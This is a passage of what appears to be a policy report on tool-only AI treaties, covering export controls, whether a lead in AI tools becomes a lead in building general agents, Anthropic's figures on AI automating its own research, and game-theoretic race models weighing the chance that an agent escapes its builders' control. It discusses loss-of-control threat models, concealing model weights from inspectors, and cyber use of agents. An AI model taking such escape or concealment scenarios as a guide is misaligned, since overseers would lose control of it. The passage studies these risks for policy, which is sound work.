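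Epoch AI expects much bigger savings from distillation for narrow abilities, and states under a tool-only treaty would mostly compete in those. A follower can also rebuild a narrow tool without training on the original's outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. This is the best direct evidence against premise 2 under open tools. But AlphaFold 2's makers wanted biologists to use it, and a military laboratory would reveal far less.

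Open weights help other lagging states more than they help China. China is the main publisher, so American companies can study its models while keeping their own closed. A middle power with few chips can download a Chinese model and adapt it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. This is a large improvement for a country that had expected to be a decade behind. An open-tools treaty would preserve that improvement unless the treaty's safety standards restricted the release of weights.

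### What a freeze would preserve

Under the frozen-frontier design, the leader's head start of a few months would become a lasting difference in quality, because its rival could no longer train the next model. An 8-point gap on Epoch AI's index would stay the same size. American companies would keep their closed models, and China would keep its own models and any that others had already released.

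Distillation might still narrow that difference. Epoch AI says a developer can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time would need 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of MIRI's 10^23 limit on further training of an existing model. Even 100 billion tokens, which Epoch AI thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected from Anthropic's models, would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The computation caps would therefore allow a lagging state to copy much from the leader's models if it could still use them. The limits on research might not allow this, and the monitored band allows only approved techniques. Copied answers also cannot fully replace the large-scale trial and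 error that gives models much of their reasoning ability.

Under a freeze, chips would limit how many copies of a model each country could run. If both countries ran the same downloaded model, the United States could run about seven copies for each one in China, judging by their shares of computing power. It could then search seven times as much software for flaws, or screen more candidate drugs, though the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. The lagging state could offset some of this with models that need less computing power. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, which are only a rough guide to how much computing power each model needs.

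The stock of chips might not stay the same either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips and keeping large groups of them in monitored buildings, but they don't propose dividing them equally. If the two countries kept getting new chips in the same proportions, the ratio would stay at about seven to one while the absolute gap grew, as in the middle row of the table. The leader could use the extra chips to run its old models in more applications.

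Yet the same authors say that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The claim is easier to understand if the lead depends on staying ahead as the frontier moves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused, so the United States has to keep developing better models to stay in front, which a halt would prevent. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and a halt would forbid many of the experiments that benefit most from a large stock of chips. Epoch AI also thinks that leading companies could widen the gap by using ever better AI to speed up their own research, even if the difference in chips stayed the same, and a halt would prevent this too.

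Both claims can be true. A freeze preserves most of the lead that exists on the day it begins, but removes the leader's best chance of a much larger one. In the example, a lagging state that expected to grow at 30% while the leader grew at 40% would be at 0.48 after five years without a treaty. A freeze that held it at 0.70 would lock in its disadvantage but still leave it better off. A lagging state would lose from the freeze only if it expected to grow faster than the leader. China might be such a state in the long run. Epoch AI doubts that China will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, but thinks it is more likely to catch up in chipmaking over longer periods.

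### Which clauses produce lock-in

Some treaty rules may be burdensome without locking in the leader's advantage. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP on new training runs applies to every member, so a lagging state can work its way up to it. The same is true of common safety standards for tools and inspections that cover everyone equally. The ban on general agents removes a possible shortcut to parity, but a state can still build better tools.

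Rules lock in the leader's advantage when they fix each state's position relative to the others. The clearest case is permanent export controls between members, because they restrict only the lagging state's supply. If a treaty leaves such controls in force, they remain one government's policy, but they have the same effect on a state that has given up the alternative. MIRI's draft avoids some of this problem by directing its chip controls mainly at states outside the agreement, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

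Existing models are a second source of the leader's advantage, because a treaty that lets each state keep what it trained before the deadline, and bans everyone from training anything as good again, rewards whoever finished first. Drafters could avoid this by letting lagging states train, under inspection, up to the level of the best model still in service. Scher and colleagues would probably object that this allows more of the training they want to stop. The leader could instead retire its strongest models or share access to them.

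Chip quotas could preserve the leader's advantage or remove it. A quota based on current holdings would fix the present ratio of about seven to one. An equal quota would remove the difference over time, but the leader would have to accept fewer chips than it could afford, and the lagging state would gain hardware that could also shorten its breakout time. A leader worried about cheating would therefore have a security reason to insist on a quota based on current holdings, which is the clause its rival most resents.

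Limits on research can also lock in the leader's advantage. A ban that stopped both Huawei and Nvidia from improving on their current AI chips would hurt Huawei more, because its best chip still has only about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A common ceiling at the level of Nvidia's current chips would let Huawei keep improving until it caught up. Restrictions on efficient training methods raise a similar problem, since a state with few chips depends more on efficiency than one with many. Even the open-tools design could have this effect if its rules on dangerous research covered the methods that lagging states use to build ordinary tools.

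## Whether a lead in tools is also a lead in building general agents

Premise 3 is that a general agent would close the gap in tools. Whether it would depends partly on how quickly the leading state could build one too. A lagging state that finished first could use its advantage for a long time if the leader needed two years, but the advantage would hardly matter if the leader needed only two months. High conversion, meaning that a lead in tools is also a lead in building agents, therefore lowers p, the lagging state's chance of restoring parity.

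Nobody has measured how much a lead in tools helps a state gain a lead in building general agents. A state's tools might directly help it build agents, as a program that speeds up training does. Tools and agents might also both depend on something else, such as a large stock of chips. A lagging state deciding whether to defect doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since it faces the same rival either way. The distinction matters more to the treaty's drafters, because banning a particular tool would leave the leader's chips in place.

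### The inputs to a general agent

Most of the chips that run large AI tools could also train a general agent, and revenue from the leader's tools helps to pay for those chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an economic feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which makes the AI better. A state whose companies sold tools worldwide would therefore accumulate hardware for a general agent as a by-product. A state that led in factory robots might not, because the processors inside robots would be of little use in a data centre.

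A lead in tools also provides some of the electricity needed to build general agents, because a data centre that serves medical tools has a grid connection that a training run could use. But a lead in tools does little to win over local residents. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by The Economist of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. A lagging state that built power stations and transmission lines faster would have an advantage that would not show up in a comparison of tools.

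Most data from narrow tools is too specialised to help train general agents. An archive of X-rays can teach a model to read X-rays but not to run a company. Coding assistants are an exception, since they record how people divide a long job into steps and correct mistakes. Developers also need practice environments, where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could help design these, which would favour the state with the best coding tools.

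Researchers who build tools keep some of the skills they would need to build agents. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) notes that AlphaFold uses the transformer, the same basic design as most language models. An engineer who worked on proteins for ten years under a treaty would still understand that design, but would have no recent practice in training a model to carry out long tasks. A country can also lead in research without leading in products. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2026) reports that China leads in AI research while the United States leads in developing notable models.

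Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Tool developers would continue to find improvements that could also help train agents, because a small coding model and a large agent can share training methods. But many of the best methods may help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lagging state with few chips might therefore know a method and gain little from it. If a treaty confined everyone to small models, tool developers in both the leading and lagging states would also learn less about building large ones.

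The remaining input is software that speeds up research, and tools differ most in how much they contribute to it. A protein-structure predictor does nothing to speed up a training run. A chip-design system helps, because better processors can serve any kind of AI, but chips take years to design and manufacture. A program that optimises code can help within days by shortening the next training run.

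### AlphaEvolve as a borderline tool

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-documented code optimiser. A user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a second program to score the results. Gemini, Google's family of general language models, receives earlier attempts with their scores and proposes new edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program and feeds the most promising ones into the next round.

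Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in their data centres. A poor rule can fill a machine's memory while its processors sit idle, so the machine can't accept more work. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when it announced AlphaEvolve, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

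The engineers also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel used in Gemini's training. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic operation on an AI chip, in this case multiplying large grids of numbers. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster on average, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The engineers probably gained more from saving their own time, since a few days of automated experiments replaced several months of work on the kernel.

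The result for chip design was weaker. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and the designers confirmed that they could remove the bits. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary design software found the same improvement later in the process.

These savings are small, and some can't grow much. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic way to score each attempt, which excludes problems that people have to test by hand. In a race to build general agents, AlphaEvolve would slightly widen a leader's lead over a rival without it, but a 1% saving would not decide the outcome.

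The lagging state could probably obtain something similar anyway. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems and did well with open-weight models. Google Cloud also offers AlphaEvolve itself to businesses. With either system, a lagging state would still have to build its own equivalent of the records and simulator that Google used to test the new scheduling rule on its data centres.

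A tool-only treaty could treat AlphaEvolve as a tool or as a general system. People choose the problem, define success and decide whether to use the result, so it resembles a tool. But the models inside it are general, and Novikov and colleagues found that it works better as those models improve. If a treaty allowed the program but banned the best models, the program would lose much of its future value to the leader. Under MIRI's draft, the limits on efficiency research would probably stop Google's engineers from using AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, though the engineers could presumably still use it to schedule hospital software.

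### How much AI now speeds up AI research

A lead in tools would carry over to building general agents much more if the leader could keep AI systems that do a large share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives detailed figures on how the company uses its Claude models to develop new ones. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index of Claude's share of research that Anthropic added in September.

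| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (%) before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Average speed-up on a training-code task | About 3-fold in May 2025 | About 52-fold in April 2026 |
| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged, or accepted into the company's software, eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People still direct and review the work, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside the company.

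In the training-code task, Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and tries to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test shows that Claude is far better than people at one well-defined part of research, but it doesn't measure how well Claude chooses what to research. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals.

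In a second experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom, asking them to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost through weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

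In the research index, "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with people on more than 90% of the measured work, and does none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI has made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In March, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced about four times as much with Claude, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be lower. METR (2026), which tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI, had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey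 gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. An employee's own tasks can also speed up more than the company's research does, since experiments still have to wait for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether these gains could feed on themselves. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or more chips. It occurs if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

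r × e × c > 1

Here *r* is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, *e* is how much research effort grows when models become more capable, and *c* is how much a model's capability rises when algorithms improve. Each is a ratio of proportional changes. The paper estimates *r* at about 1 and *c* at about 6.5, so *e* would have to be greater than about 0.15. That means each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

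They then estimate how much engineers have gained from AI per index point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Even the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be only about 9% per point, and a twofold gain would be about 4%.

The feedback loop therefore doesn't appear to sustain itself yet, though the calculation is rough and its authors expect the effect to grow. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors leads to runaway growth within six years.

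The main problem with applying this evidence to a tool-only treaty is that it comes from general systems. Claude writes code, runs experiments and works for hours with limited supervision, so a strict treaty might ban it, and the leader would lose much of the speed-up. A looser treaty might ban systems that lead research but allow close collaboration under human direction. Judging by the September figures, Claude could then still take part in most of Anthropic's current research. The leader could keep such assistants for developing tools and use them to build general agents if the treaty collapsed.

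A strong feedback loop could also make a small lead decisive. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with slightly different skills could end up with very different capabilities. If the race restarted and the leader had better research assistants, it might pull away within months. But a lagging state that had started in secret and reached the self-sustaining stage first would gain the same advantage.

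### Agents the leader has already built

The leader would have another advantage that doesn't depend on its tools. Its companies would have spent years before the treaty building systems close to general agents, and their engineers would remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. The companies would also have unpublished training code, data and practice environments. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems, so a rival couldn't reconstruct all of this from public papers.

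A state might also keep its models from before the treaty. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Even if inspectors watched a company delete its weights, they would find it hard to prove that no copy remained. A state with a hidden copy could run the old model again as soon as it had enough chips. It would then start from the level it had reached before the treaty, with the old model as a working research assistant.

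A near-peer such as China would have its own models and much of the same know-how as the leader. The leader's advantage is greater over countries that have never trained a frontier model, but even that may not last. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

Know-how should also fade as engineers retire or forget details and old software stops working on new chips. A leader that obeyed the treaty would still have almost all of its practical experience after two years, but might have little left after twenty, which would put the lagging state closer to an equal start. A lagging state that intended to defect would therefore do better to wait, if it could be sure that the leader was complying and that the gap in tools was not growing too quickly.

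### How conversion affects the incentive to defect

Conversion can determine who wins a restarted race. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a lagging state needs 24 months to build a general agent in secret, and the leader discovers the project after nine months and immediately starts its own. If conversion is low and the leader also needs 24 months, it finishes nine months after the lagging state. If conversion is high and the leader needs only 12 months, it finishes three months before the lagging state.

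High conversion thus makes defection less attractive. With the report's earlier illustrative values and a 10% chance that others stop the project, a lagging state gains by defecting only if p is above about 32%. It might have that chance with a nine-month head start over the leader's agent, but probably not if it expected to finish second. This deterrent depends on the leader being willing to respond, and a government that had disbanded its research teams, or that feared general agents too much to build one, might not start its own project.

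High conversion leaves the lagging state with little to gain by cheating on the treaty, but it also gives that state more reason to fear that the leader will cheat. If the leader can build a general agent in 12 months, it can break out faster than its rival, and every improvement in its tools might shorten that time further.

If a lead in tools gives little advantage in building general agents, both effects reverse. The leader's progress in medicine or logistics would look less threatening, because it wouldn't bring the leader much closer to a general agent. But the lagging state could enter a race to build agents from nearly the same position as the leader, even if it had no hope of catching up in tools. Building the agents that the treaty forbids would then be its best chance of parity.

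Drafters could change how much a lead in tools converts into a lead in building general agents by choosing which tools to permit. Banning AI systems that optimise training code or run experiments would remove part of the leader's ability to break out quickly, which should reassure the lagging state. It would also slow the leader's response to cheating. The leader would still have its chips and most of its know-how, so the ban probably couldn't bring conversion close to zero between the United States and China. Conversion could already be very low between two states with similar chips and experience if one led only in medical tools.

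### Whether a first general agent would restore parity

Premise 3 also assumes that if the lagging state finished first, its one new general agent could make up for the leader's large set of mature tools. A general agent at human level would lose to AlphaGo at Go and to AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes. Years of permitted development could give the leader many such tools, each better than people at its task and already used in the leader's hospitals, factories and armed forces.

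The best reply is that an agent can use tools and build new ones. It could download published systems, as a human engineer would, and write software for tasks that its own country's tools couldn't handle. AlphaEvolve offers some support for this. It can work on many kinds of problems, yet it improved on the results of a more specialised AI system built to find faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers. But answers to that problem can be scored automatically, and this kind of software works best on such problems.

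An agent could also supply skilled labour that the lagging state lacks. A government with one working copy could start others as fast as it could find chips to run them. Anthropic expects that companies whose employees direct AI agents could do the work of companies many times their size. But the lagging state would have fewer chips than the leader and could probably use only some of them without revealing the project.

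Suppose the two states in the earlier example, at 100 and 70, would each improve their tools by 40% a year without the agent. In nine months, the leader would go from 100 to about 129. To catch up by then, the lagging state would have to improve its tools by about 84% instead of 29%. The agent would therefore have to make its progress about 2.4 times as fast, counting each doubling as the same amount of progress. Anthropic, with some of the world's best models and far more chips than a secret project could use, hasn't yet doubled the speed of its research. A true general agent would be more capable than those models, so 2.4 may be possible, but the lagging state would have to reach that speed almost as soon as the agent worked.

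New weapons and drugs would take longer than nine months to reach soldiers and patients. Businesses have also been slow to benefit from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. A general agent might spread faster because it would need less help from people, but it probably wouldn't transform a national economy before the leader had an agent too. The leader could then run more copies, and parity might last only a few months.

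Cyber operations are the main exception. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems, and that fixing them became slower than finding them. A lagging state's agent might do something similar soon after it first worked, although a leader with mature security tools would already have repaired many of the flaws. But the lagging state might only want to threaten enough damage to deter the leader from using its own cyber tools, and a few unrepaired flaws in the right systems could be enough for that.

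## Whether the danger of general agents removes the incentive to build them

Premise 5 is that a lagging state would expect to gain more from a general agent than it would lose through penalties and danger. The best reply is that if a general agent would probably escape its builders' control, building one wouldn't help the state catch up, so the state would have no reason to break the treaty.

### A race that both sides lose

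In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and he doubts they will find a way to control it in time if companies keep scaling up quickly.

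He also thinks states would give up little by waiting, because tools can deliver almost everything people now hope to get from AI. He expects that two rivals that kept to tools would gain far more than either could by taking over the rest of the planet. This argument is about absolute wealth, so it appeals less to a lagging state, which worries about its strength compared with the leader's. His point about control still applies to a lagging state, since an agent that nobody controls is no use to any government.

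Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a government that understood the danger would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it, because its own leaders would die if anyone broke it. They point to North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies, because it understands that nobody would win a nuclear war.

The comparison with North Korea is weaker than it looks, because North Korea could build a bomb without destroying itself and gained security simply by owning one. For Yudkowsky and Soares, building a superintelligence is itself fatal, so a lagging state would have to regard building a general agent as equivalent to *using* a nuclear weapon. A government that thought it could keep the agent under guard as a deterrent might instead see North Korea as an example to follow.

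Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders might not see the danger, and they expect a coalition to deter them. They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom announcing that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. That might well stop a small state, but the argument for defection is strongest for a near-peer, most obviously China, which is on the list. If China were considering defection, the coalition would lose one of its most powerful members and have to threaten a nuclear power.

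### Why a lagging state might accept the danger

Leaders who don't believe in the danger won't be deterred by it, and those who do may still build general agents. Tegmark observes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and others who favour rapid scaling agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will not lose control of it. Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Governments may act differently from companies, but these cases show that people can take the danger seriously and keep developing AI.

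A 10% risk also makes the race different from the one Tegmark describes, in which catastrophe is almost certain and the winner and loser share the same fate. The winner would instead come out ahead nine times in ten, and a desperate government might take that gamble. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A government that relied on the typical expert would therefore also see the race as a gamble.

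An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

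This reasoning fits an open race better than a treaty. Suppose that only the first general agent matters and that it carries a 10% risk whoever builds it. In an open race, a state that joins faces roughly the same 10% risk it would have faced anyway. If the leader is obeying a treaty, the lagging state's project raises the risk from near zero to 10%, and the state can no longer excuse itself by saying that somebody else would have taken the risk.

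Fear of permanent subordination could motivate a lagging state to build a general agent despite the danger. A state that expects to remain weak has less to lose from the gamble than a secure one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since players' position in a simplified race affected how safely they chose to develop. The evidence is preliminary because the effect appeared in exploratory analyses that were not registered in advance, the race was short, and the experiment tested only risks to the players themselves. A government deciding whether to endanger its whole population might be more careful.

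### How rivalry makes the danger worse

The chance of catastrophe also depends on how carefully the builders work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

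The number μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill and one can overtake the others by dropping a few precautions, but a weak team can't win that way when μ is large.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

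Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

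s = μ/(en)

If this gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. When everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. Setting μ at 1.5 in the paper's formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

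| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. A race in which teams know nothing about capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which they know only their own or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions.

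The teams in the model can't agree to stop, so it describes what might happen after a tool-only treaty had broken down. It suggests that a lagging state can't simply rely on a survey of experts to estimate its chance of losing control. A government that feared its rival and was rushing to finish before inspectors found its project would probably build a more dangerous agent than a careful laboratory would.

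In the model, close races are also the most dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a leader runs a 20% risk of disaster when it is 0.8 ahead and a 70% risk when it is only 0.3 ahead. Helping a lagging state catch up might therefore reduce its grievance but make any later race more dangerous, at least if the help also improved its ability to build general agents.

Information may have the opposite effect while a treaty still holds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, much as Tegmark would expect. But they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. Inspectors might avoid part of this dilemma by confirming that neither state was training a general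 agent, without revealing how quickly each could build one.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. A government that expected the leading state to destroy its political system might have this preference. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought a central question was whether loss of control would be worse than permanent authoritarian rule. People who agree on every technical fact about AI could answer that question differently and so disagree about whether to race.

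### When two blocs would keep an agreement

Aarne and Petrie let the rivals choose not to race at all. Either of the two blocs can secretly defect, for example by training a banned model, and the race begins once the other bloc finds out.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| U(C) | Value of continued cooperation | 1 |
| U(W) | Value of winning the race without a catastrophe | At most 1.5 |
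| P(doom) | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe, including war or misuse | At least 0.1 |
| P(W\|D) | Chance that the first to defect wins the race | Near 0.5 if the other side finds out quickly |

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. The first defector's expected payoff is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and the other bloc's is the same with 1 − P(W|D) as the last term. The agreement is stable if

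U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

With the values in the table, this gives the threshold of about 74% mentioned earlier.

The value of victory is set at 1.5 times that of cooperation as a compromise. A state that valued every extra piece of territory and wealth equally might put it at between 2 and 10 times, while a state content with its present position would put it near 1. The assumed risk of catastrophe is higher than the survey's 5% because the surveyed researchers' estimates allowed for possible cooperation between countries and probably left out disasters short of extinction.

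If the danger is great enough, even a bloc that is certain to win should not defect. According to the condition above, this happens when P(doom) is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third if U(W) is 1.5. The paper prints the threshold as 1/U(W), which agrees with its own condition only when U(W) is 2. For an ambitious state that values victory at 4, the printed formula gives a threshold of 25%, but the correct figure is 75%.

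Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications, and consider one of the most important to be the model's treatment of conquest by a rival as no better than destruction. States would probably prefer being conquered by people to being destroyed by AI, which makes defection more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. The model also treats victory and catastrophe as all-or-nothing, and assumes that any violation ends the agreement. Real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre, and an agreement might survive the smaller ones. A defector that was nearly certain to win could also use part of its lead to work more safely, so the model somewhat overstates how stable very weak agreements would be.

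### When one side starts behind

Aarne and Petrie discuss unequal starting points only when they ask whether states would join an agreement. They think a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race might still sign, but if victory is worth 1.5, this requires a risk of catastrophe above about 17%. They also suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. They do not work out whether a lagging state would stay in the agreement, and the extension that follows is not theirs.

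Suppose catastrophe is still worth 0 and victory 1.5, but losing the race is worth 0.2, because a defeated country survives. The lagging state has a 30% chance of winning if it defects first. Racing would be worth 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.59 without the risk of catastrophe, and is worth 0.59 × (1 − P(doom)) with it. The state defects if this is more than the treaty is worth to it.

| What the treaty is worth to the lagging state | Risk of catastrophe it would accept |
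|---|---|
| 1 (an equal agreement) | None, as it complies even if racing is safe |
| 0.5 (behind, but secure) | Up to about 15% |
| 0.2 (no better than losing the race) | Up to about 66% |

The danger and the chance of winning are the same in every row, yet the state that considers the treaty as bad as defeat would accept more than four times as much risk as the state that feels secure. If that first state also considered defeat as bad as catastrophe, both would be worth 0, and it would accept any risk short of certainty. The objection to Tegmark's argument therefore holds for a state in that position.

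But fear of subordination can also keep a state in the treaty. If losing the race were worth 0 while the treaty was still worth 0.5, racing would be worth only 0.45 even without any danger, and the state would comply. The effect depends on whether the government expects subordination from the treaty or from losing a race. Better treaty terms could keep a state in when warnings about AI alone would not. Under the worst terms in the table, scientists would have to convince the government that the risk was above 66%, which few experts believe. If the state had a secure position under the treaty, the threshold would be only 15%.

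### How beliefs about catastrophe change the decision

The earlier decision example counted catastrophe as −1, meaning that it was only as bad as parity was good. With a 10% chance that others would stop the project, defection was worth 0.214, compared with 0.15 for staying in the treaty. Most governments would presumably consider human extinction much worse than that. If catastrophe counts as −10 and nothing else changes, the value of defection becomes

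0.9 × (0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 10) − 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ −0.60

and the state should comply by a wide margin. In fact, it should comply once catastrophe is more than about 1.7 times as bad as parity is good.

The result depends just as much on how likely the government thinks catastrophe is. Even if catastrophe is valued at −10, a government that puts the chance of losing control below about 2% would defect. If it puts the chance at zero, defection is worth 0.34, however bad catastrophe would be.

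### What Washington and Beijing say about the danger

When reporters asked President Trump on 10 September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any," according to Mason. He worried instead that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not "win AI", and he estimated its lead over China at about a year. Three days later, he rejected calls from the industry to slow down. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that he accepted the possibility of guardrails but said that "negative forces" were exaggerating the risks.

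Trump's tone had changed slightly by November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

Trump speaks for the leading state, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of how a lagging state would see the race. Still, if a president who believes he is a year ahead considers losing unacceptable, a government that knows it is behind might feel this even more strongly. His remarks also give Beijing little reason to expect American restraint.

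Chinese official sources take loss of control more seriously but reject stopping. In July, Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on a speech by Xi, called for AI to be a trusted tool of humanity that remains safe and controllable. It also urged countries to promote AI in every industry.

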